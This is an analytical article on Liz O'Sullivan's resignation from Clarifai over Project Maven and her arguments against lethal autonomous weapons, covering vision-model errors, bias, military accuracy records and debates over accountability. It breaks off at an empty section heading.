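# Liz O'Sullivan's case against lethal autonomous weapons

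## O'Sullivan's resignation from Clarifai and the weapons in dispute

Liz O'Sullivan is an American technology executive who resigned in January 2019 from Clarifai, a New York company that makes image-recognition software, after its chief executive declined to rule out supplying technology for lethal autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Campaigners also call them "killer robots". O'Sullivan then argued for an international ban in essays and interviews and at the United Nations. Governments have discussed the weapons there since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. She argues partly from ethics and partly from what she saw during two years working on computer vision, the software that identifies what is in images or video.

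### Clarifai and Project Maven

Matt Zeiler founded Clarifai in 2013. Customers used its software to find nudity on websites, sort goods in online shops and look for signs of disease in medical images. O'Sullivan joined in early 2017. She told Julia Angwin (2021), then editor of the technology news site The Markup, that her team gathered images, sent them to annotators around the world for labelling, and tried to train models on the labelled images with as little discriminatory bias as possible. In her July 2019 essay for NBC, *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*, she called herself head of data operations, while UNC Alumni, the publication of her old university's alumni association, lists her as director of customer solutions. She may have held both posts. Neither was in defence, and she says in the NBC essay that she has no expertise in defence strategy.

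Clarifai took on military work within months of O'Sullivan's arrival. The Pentagon told NPR's Jasmine Garsd that it set up Project Maven, also called Algorithmic Warfare, in April 2017, and that the project's first task was to apply computer vision to drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (*When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons, Some Workers Take a Stand*, May 2019, carried by KQED). According to Bloomberg's 2018 report *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, the Defense Department hired Clarifai in summer 2017 and allocated $16 million to Maven for the 2018 fiscal year. About ten people at Clarifai worked on the project. One of them, Amy Liu, said the company's contract was worth $7 million for six months. Clarifai would not discuss the figure, but three people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that the contract was significantly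 larger than any of the company's commercial deals.

Some years earlier, Clarifai's staff had discussed pornographers and the military as potential customers and decided to avoid both, according to three people who knew of the conversation. Zeiler acknowledged the discussion but told Bloomberg that he had never ruled out military work.

The Maven team worked apart from everyone else. O'Sullivan remembered a closed door, a blocked window, cameras in the ceiling, spyware on the team's laptops, and colleagues who no longer came to lunch. Zeiler and his former staff disagree about how much those colleagues knew. He told NPR that he had briefed everyone on the project before anyone wrote a line of code. An employee who worked in the room told NPR anonymously that many of the people there were not entirely clear what the technology was for, and three former employees gave Bloomberg a similar account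 of the early days. There is less dispute about what the rest of the company knew, because Zeiler himself wrote in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) that the company had disclosed the work to its wider staff "as a government initiative".

Zeiler published that post on 13 June 2018. Liu had already complained to the Defense Department of a security breach, which Zeiler denied, and had then described the Maven work to *Wired*. Zeiler wrote that the aim was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians, that Maven used the same version of the software any developer could buy, and that two employees who no longer wanted to take part had moved to other projects. According to a profile by the Nobel Women's Initiative, which supports women peace activists, O'Sullivan began to wonder about the windowless room in late 2018. By then the project's name had been public for months, and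 she had read Zeiler's defence of it.

Her idea of where the work could lead probably changed later. She had been nominated to work with the board on ethics oversight, and a conversation with a friend persuaded her that autonomous weapons were not a problem for the distant future. She was particularly worried about object localization, which means finding where a given kind of object is in an image. She told UNC Alumni that a drone would need that ability to select, acquire and destroy its own targets. She would have disliked working on ordinary weapons too, but no regulation kept this software out of autonomous ones.

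### The letter, the meeting and the resignation

On the night of 16 January 2019, O'Sullivan sent Zeiler a three-page letter and copied it to the whole staff. She wrote on behalf of a group of employees, according to the Associated Press report *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019). The group asked whether Clarifai would tell its staff who the customers were and whether it would vet what they did with the software. They also asked, "Do we care if this is used to hurt people?" On military contracts, O'Sullivan asked whether Clarifai, or any private company, could even know if its software for recognising objects in aerial photographs would end up in drones that kill "without a human in the loop".

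She also asked Zeiler to sign a pledge, evidently the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Signatories promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. When the institute announced the pledge on 18 July 2018, it counted more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories, including Google DeepMind and Elon Musk (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

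O'Sullivan's own accounts get this history wrong, though the mistake does not affect her argument. In her essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work on Building Killer Robots* (2019), she says that Musk and Stephen Hawking led thousands of researchers in a pledge in 2014. In the Nobel Women's Initiative profile, she dates a letter with the same two names to 2012. The text against autonomous weapons that both men signed is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), as CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) confirms. Researchers announced the letter on 28 July 2015. It calls for a ban, but the signatories make no promise about their own work. That promise came three years later, after Hawking's death.

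Zeiler answered the letter at a staff meeting about a week later, and O'Sullivan resigned the next day. In the ACLU essay, she writes that he was "totally willing to sell autonomous weapons technology" to the government. Two months later, she gave NPR a milder version, saying he had told the staff that weapons were a likely use of the technology, "and autonomous weapons at that". Zeiler did not deny it, telling NPR that Clarifai was not going to build missiles but that he thought the technology would "make its way into autonomous weapons" through partnerships with the Defense Department and other contractors.

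Offering weapons technology for sale is different from selling a general component in the expectation that others will put it into weapons. The evidence for the second is better because both parties give it. O'Sullivan's objection depends only on that claim.

Zeiler told NPR that countries like China were already doing this and that the United States needed to step up. He said soldiers would carry out their missions more accurately with the best technology. In the worst case there might be a human life at the other end, he said, but often the target would be a bridge or a weapons cache with nobody near it. He also expected more accurate weapons to kill fewer civilians, a claim that O'Sullivan rejected because of the way vision models fail. Zeiler had commercial reasons too. He told Bloomberg that he had always seen Maven as a tryout with the Defense Department and that government contracting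 could grow faster than the commercial side. The letter asked him to limit a line of business for which he had already hired staff. In 2018 he had opened a Washington subsidiary, Neural Net One, to pursue defence and intelligence contracts, with 11 people, more than a tenth of the company's workforce.

*The New York Times* reported the meeting on 1 March 2019. The ACLU essay followed five days later.

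### What makes a weapon autonomous

In the ACLU essay, O'Sullivan says the core issue is whether a robot should be able to pick its own target from a list of potential ones and attack it "without a human approving each kill". Under this definition, the machine chooses the target and no person approves the particular attack, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. She sets the Terminator aside as something that would require artificial general intelligence, which in 2019 she did not expect in her lifetime, and her definition does not depend on that forecast.

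People in this debate describe the second condition by the human's place in the decision loop. A person must approve each attack when there is a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack without approval, but a person supervises and can intervene. O'Sullivan wrote in 2019 that the few machines capable of autonomy usually still had a human deciding whether to pull the trigger, and that supporters of autonomy wanted to move that human onto the loop.

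Their military reason, as she presents it, is that remotely piloted drones depend on a video link. The pilot can lose the picture for a few seconds at the wrong moment, and an enemy can jam the signal. A self-contained drone has neither problem. But a person supervising a drone needs a link as much as a person approving its strikes does, so a drone that keeps flying through jamming has nobody supervising it. If the jamming argument works at all, it supports more autonomy than supervised weapons have.

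The definition is somewhat hard to apply to actual weapons such as landmines, which O'Sullivan says she is not talking about. Nobody approves each death from a mine, so mines meet the second condition. They are excluded because they go off under whoever treads on them rather than picking from a list of targets. This distinction is weak, since a pressure plate is a kind of sensor. In 2021 she gave Angwin a different wording, describing machines that use "sensor input to select and destroy their own targets, especially if they're mobile". Mobility separates a mine from a drone more clearly, although "especially" makes it a matter of degree.

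O'Sullivan also excludes homing missiles, and the natural reason is that a person picks the target and the missile only follows it. The 2015 open letter similarly excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions. A missile that finds its target only after launch would be harder to classify.

O'Sullivan's example of an autonomous weapon already in use is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radar signals and, when it finds one, dives into the source and explodes. The crew that launches it has chosen an area and a kind of target, and nobody approves the dive. (She names the later model, the Harpy 2 or Harop, which an operator can also steer onto a target by camera, so the same aircraft can fall on either side of the line according to how its crew uses it.)

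By this definition, autonomous weapons existed in 2019. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) records that Chinese diplomats told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that October that such weapons did not yet exist. The two statements conflict only if they are about the same weapons, and China wanted states to agree on a definition first.

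Missile defence fits the definition of an autonomous weapon when a battery on its automatic setting chooses among incoming missiles and fires without anyone approving each shot. O'Sullivan told Angwin that campaigners do not want to outlaw such systems, because they are stationary, do not target individuals, are limited in scope and scale, and always have somebody watching. She called that watcher "a human in the loop", but by the terms of her own essay, a person who only watches is on the loop. The exemption may well be sensible, but it rests on where the weapon is and what it shoots at, rather than on the definition. The signatories of the 2015 letter make much the same exemption by asking for a ban only on "offensive" autonomous weapons.

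O'Sullivan asks her readers to imagine a drone that scans the face of someone walking down the street and decides whether that person lives. Judged by who approves each kill, this drone is no more autonomous than the Harpy. She knows it is more frightening, because it targets a human being and picks that person out by appearance. Her definition covers both weapons, but some of her arguments apply to only one. A high error rate in face recognition, for instance, is an argument against the imagined drone but not against the Harpy, which homes in on radar.

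Her account of American policy also needs correcting. She wrote in the ACLU essay that the Defense Department required a "human in the loop" for every kill decision, but had a loophole that let it approve an autonomous weapon. The policy NPR quoted that spring instead required autonomous weapons to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon kept the phrase when it reissued the directive, number 3000.09, in January 2023. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the kind of target and the moment of launch, without ever approving an individual attack. The policy therefore did not forbid the weapons O'Sullivan defines, so building them required no loophole. She was more accurate in 2021, when she told Angwin that the supposed prohibitions were "merely cosmetic". That was slightly overstated, because the directive requires senior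 officials to review new autonomous weapons, except those in some exempt categories, before development and again before fielding.

### The campaign and O'Sullivan's public statements

After resigning, O'Sullivan joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars, engineers, lawyers and activists founded in 2009. ICRAC names Noel Sharkey, Peter Asaro, Jürgen Altmann and Robert Sparrow as co-founders. It has no connection with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). ICRAC had already opposed Google's involvement in Maven. In the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*, the signatories support the more than 3,100 Google employees who wanted the company to leave the project. Google later let its contract lapse.

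ICRAC is also a co-founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2013 and now called Stop Killer Robots. The coalition counted 131 member organisations in 60 countries in its 2019 press release *Inaction by states allows tech companies and a handful of governments*. It wants a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons and keeps "meaningful human control" over the use of force, which means that a person has enough understanding, time and authority to be responsible for it. O'Sullivan's role was to join the disarmament specialists in meeting diplomats and to explain how the technology works.

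Her main statements on the subject fall within two and a half years:

- 6 March 2019: the ACLU essay, with the story of the resignation and six objections to autonomous weapons, under the headings of accidents, hacking, the "black box" problem, morality and context, war at machine speed, and escalation.
- March 2019: a side event at the CCW talks in Geneva, which she attended in the Campaign's delegation. It was her first public speaking engagement on the topic.
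- July 2019: the NBC essay, a reply to American delegates in Geneva who had claimed that automated warfare could be safe and reliable.
- 21 October 2019: a side event at UN headquarters in New York, where she spoke for ICRAC alongside the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams to an audience that included more than 100 delegates. The Campaign also held its first press conference in the building, and quoted her in that day's press release.
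- 11 September 2021: the interview with Angwin, in which she sets out what a treaty should cover.

The interview appears to be her latest public statement on weapons. Since leaving Clarifai, she has worked mostly at companies that help other firms monitor and control their AI. She co-founded Arthur, then worked at Parity, and was later chief executive of Vera. She also joined the first National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House and Congress, according to a Northern Kentucky University biography. In Vera's undated *A Letter From Our CEO*, she wrote that working within government had changed her and that it is "far too easy to criticize AI from afar". The letter is about AI in business and does not mention weapons, and the remark is too general to count as a retreat from what she had said about them. ICRAC still lists her as a member, with a job title that is some years out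 of date.

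## Errors and bias in machine target recognition

The first of the six objections in O'Sullivan's ACLU essay is accidents, the one her job had best prepared her to make. In the NBC essay, she writes that for every mistake her team at Clarifai could correct with more photos, a new and unexpected one appeared. She told Angwin that when a model misidentified a baby as a bicycle, none of the developers could explain why.

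Drawing on this experience, O'Sullivan argues that a vision model recognises only what resembles its training data, that no dataset covers everything a battlefield may contain, and that an enemy will look for whatever the dataset lacks. She concludes that an autonomous weapon is certain to make targeting errors and that nobody can predict which ones.

### Recognition outside the training data

A vision model learns from images that people have labelled. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels match the human ones, and the model can use any pattern in the pixels that improves the match. Some patterns come from the object and others from the circumstances, such as a desert background or the height at which the drone flew, and the training images alone may not let the model separate the two.

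O'Sullivan says that camera angle, light, distance, camera quality and weather all affect accuracy. A new angle changes an object's outline, poor light reduces contrast, and distance or a poor camera leaves only a few pixels of the object. Researchers call a model "brittle" when such changes make it fail. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point accepts the same premise. It gives the example of a model trained to find faces in profile against a black background, which may do worse when the background changes colour.

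O'Sullivan told the Nobel Women's Initiative that these models "can only understand something they've seen before". That is too strong, since a useful model does recognise tanks it has no photographs of. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how much difference models can tolerate when detecting people from the air. They trained three detectors on search-and-rescue images taken in clear daylight, then altered the test images to imitate rain, smoke, dust, floodwater, blur and failing light. On one of their two datasets, the detectors missed at most 11% of the people in simulated rain that they had found in clear conditions. With the light cut to about a twentieth, which is a dim dusk rather than darkness, all three detectors missed everyone on both datasets. In 300 real night images from drones, 2 of 759 people were found.

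The results for smoke and dust are better evidence of unpredictability than the failure of daylight models at night, which anyone might have guessed. At the highest strength, smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, yet one detector still found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. Extra training on mildly darkened images recovered between 6 and 19 percentage points at the darkest level, but it reduced accuracy somewhat in other conditions and did not help with real night images. O'Sullivan had described much the same thing at Clarifai. However, these were small civilian detectors, and a military drone can carry a thermal camera.

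The NBC essay also cites research suggesting that vision models identify objects by texture rather than shape or colour. This is evidently the finding of Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. Given a cat with elephant skin, a standard network ranked "Indian elephant" first, at 64%. People relied on shape far more often. The same network learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on stylised images, so the bias came from the training data, not the network's design.

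Newer work has superseded the general claim. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the second object's texture covered the whole background in the earlier test images, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes. They instead removed one cue at a time and compared 20 people with 12 models. With texture smoothed away, people kept 98% of their accuracy, an older standard network 80% and the best newer model 95%. When they cut the images into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, the older network kept 28%, while people and the best newer model both kept 76%.

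O'Sullivan's version still holds in one case that matters to her, overhead images of land. Models that Burgert and colleagues trained on these images lost a great deal of accuracy without texture. A drone's view is closer to those images than to a photograph of a cat, although telling farmland from housing is a different task from finding a vehicle.

### Adversarial attacks and hacking

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose through an adversarial attack, which alters an image or object so that a vision model misclassifies it. The model's output depends on thousands of pixels together, so tiny changes to many of them can alter the output without the image looking odd to a person. O'Sullivan compares this to chaff, the strips of aluminium that confused radar in the Second World War, and imagines tanks driving under a net of reflective confetti.

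Altering pixels requires access to the image, but an army in the field can usually alter only the scene. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, recognition software in Ukraine counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but it constantly needs new data as the enemy changes methods. Most of O'Sullivan's examples would make a weapon miss soldiers. They endanger bystanders only if the weapon then picks another target, or if a disguise makes a harmless object look like one.

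In the ACLU essay, O'Sullivan also argues that operators cannot recall a drone that accepts no commands after launch, but that accepting commands, even if only through a "kill switch", makes a drone vulnerable to hacking. She imagines an enemy switching off a swarm or turning it on its owners.

The dilemma is less strict than O'Sullivan makes it. If "stop" is the only message a drone accepts, a hacker who forges it can disable the drone but cannot redirect it, unless the receiver's software has a flaw. A timer can end a mission without a radio link, but it cannot end one early if something goes wrong.

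Removing the channel would not make the weapon secure either. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven and is also a member of ICRAC, points out in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots* that hackers have broken into computers that had never been on the internet. She notes that remotely piloted drones have the same weakness, but nobody directly controls an autonomous weapon, so an attacker might change its behaviour without anyone noticing straight away.

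### Accuracy in military use

Maven is the best public test of O'Sullivan's argument because the Pentagon moved its models from one kind of terrain to another. The first reports were good. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week after combat trials began, the models identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, gives a less flattering account in her 2026 book on the project. According to a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and more than half of its detections were wrong even after they had begun to use it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said part of the trouble was that the software processed each video frame separately,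 so its marks flickered on and off, and that it picked up everything. The two figures may not conflict, because a model can label 80% of the real objects correctly and still be wrong in most of its detections if it also marks enough things that are not there.

The models later became good enough in desert conditions. Manson told The Wire China that in the Philippines their accuracy fell to 30% or lower against a green background and unfamiliar objects. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and the vendors retrained the models. The failures were severe, which supports O'Sullivan's argument, but temporary, which weakens it. Even so, a weapon that needs weeks of retraining is at its worst in the opening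 days of a war.

The Air Force had a similar result with an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its training images showed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said its confidence was nevertheless 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An operator could not have fixed this by setting the program to hold fire when its confidence was low.

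The best figures against O'Sullivan's case come from Ukraine's drones. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes onboard software that finds the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, then looks for military equipment in live video during the final approach. CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at 70% to 80% with autonomous navigation and 10% to 20% without it. A Ukrainian official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor gave higher rates for piloted drones, 30% to 50% for most units and as little as 10% for new pilots, but these are still well below the CSIS figure for autonomous navigation. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision already in use, and an aim of fitting all front-line drones with them.

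But these rates mostly measure how well drones steer to targets that people chose, so they are weak evidence of how well software would choose targets. The same official named jamming as the main problem for pilots, and a drone that flies the last stretch by itself avoids it. In the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers describe one such drone as striking autonomously after an operator has determined the target.

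### Who bears the errors

At the UN in October 2019, O'Sullivan predicted "disproportionate false fatalities and error rates with people of colour, people with disabilities" and anyone else whom the builders' own bias had excluded from the training sets (UNifeed, *UN / Killer Robots*, 2019). She had made a similar argument in Geneva that March. According to Digital Watch's *Public views on fully autonomous weapons* (2019), she said that training on disabled people was incomplete, which would raise error rates with civilians and the wounded.

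Target recognition systems can make several kinds of error: a detector can fail to detect a person, a face-recognition system can match a stranger to someone on a list, and a classifier can label a civilian as a fighter. Training data that leaves out a group could cause any of these errors, but not all of them would lead to the death of the person concerned.

Most of the evidence on how errors differ between groups concerns people the detectors miss. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds ethnicity and sex labels to a set of face photographs, reviews earlier tests of face detection and finds dark-skinned people at a disadvantage in all of them. The tests disagree on sex, with one favouring women and another men. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier findings that pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars miss children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than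 people with lighter skin. Its own experiments compare eight detectors by the position of a pedestrian's legs and elbows, the direction of the body and hidden joints. Pose is probably the closest of these measures to disability, since someone on crutches or in a wheelchair has an outline that is rare in ordinary street images.

A self-driving car may run over a pedestrian it fails to detect, but a drone that hunts people does not attack a person it fails to detect. Missed detection causes false fatalities only when the weapon relies on detecting people as a safeguard, for example to call off a strike on a vehicle because people are nearby. In that case the groups in these studies would be in more danger, but O'Sullivan did not say she meant this case.

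If a weapon searches for a particular face, as the imagined drone in the ACLU essay does, a false match leads directly to a death. Even a false-match rate of one in a thousand would pick out about ten strangers in a crowd of 10,000. Studies of face detection do not measure false matches. Stop Killer Robots argues that face-recognition datasets favour light-skinned and outwardly masculine faces, which is a reason to expect matching accuracy to differ between groups but does not establish an error rate.

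O'Sullivan told Angwin that she worried about "false fatalities", most of which would probably come from mistaking civilians for fighters. Exclusion from the training data may not explain that error. If the footage comes from one country and the annotators label armed local men as fighters, the model may learn to treat local clothes or vehicles as signs of a fighter, which would put the people who appear in the data most often at risk. The Maven figures above don't separate people by group, so they can't be used to test either explanation. O'Sullivan also told Angwin that drone images are small and extremely low in resolution. At that size, skin colour is likely to matter less than clothing, posture or what someone is carrying, so the face studies apply mainly to drones that come close.

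A hypothetical example shows how much such an error rate matters. A drone watches 10,000 people, 10 of whom are fighters. Its software detects 95% of fighters and raises a false alarm on 1% of civilians. On average, it flags 9.5 fighters and about 100 civilians. More than 90% of the people flagged are therefore civilians, even though the software classifies about 99% of all the people correctly.

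Suppose that for 1,000 of those civilians the false-alarm rate is 10%. They account for 100 false alarms, and the other 8,990 civilians for about 90. The first group makes up about a tenth of the civilians but receives about 53% of the false alarms. O'Sullivan's word "disproportionate" would be accurate for that gap, but the gap is an assumption.

The totals depend heavily on where the drone is. Among 100 people of whom 50 are fighters, the original software would flag, on average, 47.5 fighters and 0.5 civilians. Error rates that could be tolerable over a trench line could be terrible over a town, where a smaller share of the people are fighters.

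### Whether machines or people err less

When Angwin objected that people already miss their targets with drones, so machines will be better, O'Sullivan called this "a faith-based argument" and said she had seen no evidence that computers identify human qualities better than people do. She argued that a person's intent can't be seen from outside, that the images are poor, and that even a small gain in accuracy would have to be weighed against swarms of a thousand drones.

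The reply about evidence was fair in 2021 but needs narrowing now. Kraus relates that during a raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Ukraine's hit rates also favour the machine. The record on recognition in general is mixed. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had no baseline for human performance and found it hard to compare the machine with people. In tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%.

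None of this shows that software can tell civilians from fighters better than people can, and one case shows the difference between finding a target and judging who it is. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the attack killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, says that all three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person fatally misjudged who was in it.

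In *Maven's dawn*, a companion investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the United States introduced Maven there. The rise may have other causes, but people who say Maven made strikes safer cannot cite Somalia as evidence.

O'Sullivan's point about intent is also true of human analysts, who cannot see intent in the same blurred video. An American drone strike that did not use Maven killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who believed that better software would have saved them, but this is speculation. O'Sullivan's point counts against machines in particular only if the human has more than the picture to go on, such as an understanding of the situation.

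The strongest part of her reply is about scale, because more attacks can produce more mistakes even if the machine is more accurate. If a force makes 100 attacks and 10% of them are wrong, it makes 10 mistakes. With half the error rate and 1,000 attacks, it makes 50. According to GZERO Media (2026), large language models raised the number of targets that Maven can process from around 1,000 a day to 5,000. If strikes rose in the same proportion, the error rate would have to fall by four-fifths to keep the number of mistakes the same.

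However, not every target stored in a computer is attacked, and greater accuracy can reduce the number of weapons needed. At a hit rate of 15%, it takes about seven drones to hit one target, and at 75% it takes one or two. Commanders could then choose to launch fewer drones or attack more targets. Manson told Hendrix that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, but she added that AI was not necessarily the reason.

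On that first day, a Tomahawk missile also struck an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. According to satellite analysis in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. This makes an outdated record seem a more likely cause than a misread image, although it proves neither. Checking old records takes time, and GZERO reports that Manson worries faster targeting leaves less time.

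Multiplying one drone's error rate by the number of drones in a swarm doesn't account for errors they share. A thousand drones running the same model are likely to misread the same unfamiliar object in the same way, perhaps within the same few minutes. A thousand pilots would make different mistakes, and those who saw an early one could warn the rest.

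## Accountability, moral judgement and machine speed

If software could recognise targets as well as people do, O'Sullivan's argument from error would be much weaker. Her other arguments would still apply, because an accurate weapon could kill without anyone being accountable, kill a person whom a soldier would have spared, or act too fast for a supervisor to stop it.

### The black-box argument

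In the ACLU essay, O'Sullivan writes that even the programmers of an AI system often cannot know why it reached a result. When people ask why a weapon killed someone, she says, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do". Her argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can say why the model chose this target.
2. Without the reason, nobody can judge whether the killing was justified.
3. If nobody can judge the killing, nobody has to answer for it.

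The claim that nobody can explain the model's choice is broadly true. The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that users often cannot know how a machine-learning system reaches its output. But if the weapon transmits its records before it explodes, investigators can still see which image the model received and what score it gave. They can also run the model again on altered images to find out which details change the result, which nobody can do with a soldier. Some newer models also write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced the answers.

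People may still be able to judge the killing. The ICRC distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing what outcome it will produce, and notes that tight limits on task, area and duration make the outcome easier to predict. A commander who cannot explain how a model distinguishes a tank from a tractor may know how often it confuses them on similar terrain. Investigators can ask who the victim was, what the test results were and whether the commander ignored them.

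Human motives are opaque too. A soldier who shoots a farmer may lie about the reason or not know it, but courts still reach verdicts from what the soldier saw, knew and had orders to do. O'Sullivan replies that a soldier "can be held accountable for those decisions". This is a fair point, though it concerns punishment more than explanation. A court can question a soldier, compare the answers with other testimony and send the soldier to prison. Criminal law also often depends on what the accused knew or intended, and because an image classifier has no intentions, the court would have to find them in somebody else.

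Thompson Chengeta, a lawyer from ICRAC, described where to look at the March 2019 side event in Geneva at which O'Sullivan also spoke. According to Digital Watch, he matched four stages of human decision with four kinds of liability:

| Human decision | Liability |
|---|---|
| Producing the weapon | Civil or business liability |
| A state authority's use of the weapon | State responsibility |
| The initial command to deploy it | Command responsibility |
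| Targeting | Individual responsibility |

An autonomous weapon removes the person who picks the target, but the maker, the state and the commander remain as possible defendants after an unexplained killing. Chengeta nevertheless wanted a ban, and each is a less satisfactory defendant than a soldier who pulled a trigger. A state can pay compensation but cannot go to prison. A company that sells a general component may not know that it went into a weapon. O'Sullivan was making this point when she asked Zeiler about aerial photography.

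Accountability is hardest to establish for commanders. Human Rights Watch explains in its *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. The organisation argues that extending this rule to a machine's unforeseeable actions would be legally difficult and unfair.

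But O'Sullivan's argument that errors are guaranteed makes those actions more foreseeable. A commander who has heard that warning cannot predict whom the weapon will wrongly kill, but can hardly claim to be surprised when it wrongly kills someone. Launching it over a crowded town anyway looks more like recklessness than bad luck.

O'Sullivan seems to have moved towards this view. In Geneva, three weeks after the essay, she said that the black box makes accountability harder to oversee, which is a weaker claim than saying that no answer exists. In 2021, she told Angwin that people decide whether to arm these machines, and that if something goes wrong, "that's on us". She can defend only the weaker claim, which supports strict testing and record-keeping and counts against a weapon that makes either impossible.

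### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who co-founded ICRAC, made a different argument twelve years before O'Sullivan's essay. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers after they have laid down their weapons. It knows that they want to surrender but has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

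Sparrow then asks who could be tried for the crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the risk, and in any case could not predict what a system that learns from experience would decide. The commander ordered the flight, but the orders did not determine what the aircraft did. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that mattered to us. Sparrow thinks a war is just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so it is wrong to use a type of weapon that typically makes this impossible. He compares such machines with child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too immature to bear responsibility themselves.

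O'Sullivan objects that the reason for the killing is unknown, whereas Sparrow assumes it is known and argues that this doesn't settle who is responsible. A perfect method of explaining AI models would therefore answer O'Sullivan's argument but not Sparrow's. The arguments also apply to different weapons. Sparrow's requires a machine with something like goals of its own, and he accepted that the weapons of 2007 were more like artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land off target. O'Sullivan's already applies to an ordinary image classifier, which has no goals. The arguments share one premise, since Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know the killer's reasons as well as who was responsible.

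Sparrow still applies the distinction to current weapons. In August 2026 *The New York Times* reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians. In a Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous. He said people had decided that it would attack gas tanks, picked the service station and fired the drone towards it. On his account there is no accountability gap, because the people who made those choices can answer for the deaths.

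Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that the gap would exist even for Sparrow's advanced machine. They point to Joseph Kony, who is plainly responsible for the killings carried out by children his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. They argue that giving a weapon to anyone who lacks the technical and moral competence to use it is negligent, even if that person is nearly competent, just as a driving instructor would be negligent to hand a learner the keys and walk away. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and locates responsibility in the military chain of command.

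Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap, between responsibility and blame. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which the two philosophers call its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody may be at fault, because the extra money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. A company that sells a malaria drug knowing that a few patients will hallucinate is responsible for the hallucinations, but not to blame if the drug is as safe as it should be. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of a robot that occasionally kills the wrong person, provided the risk falls on people fairly. In their view, governments have to set the standard.

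This is a good answer to Sparrow, but it depends on testing. A government cannot enforce a tolerance level if nobody knows the weapon's error rate in the place where it will be used, and Maven's record shows how much that rate can change with the terrain. The bridge is also easier to justify than the weapon, because the people who risk crossing it also benefit from it, whereas the villagers under a drone may get only the risk.

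### Judging whom to spare

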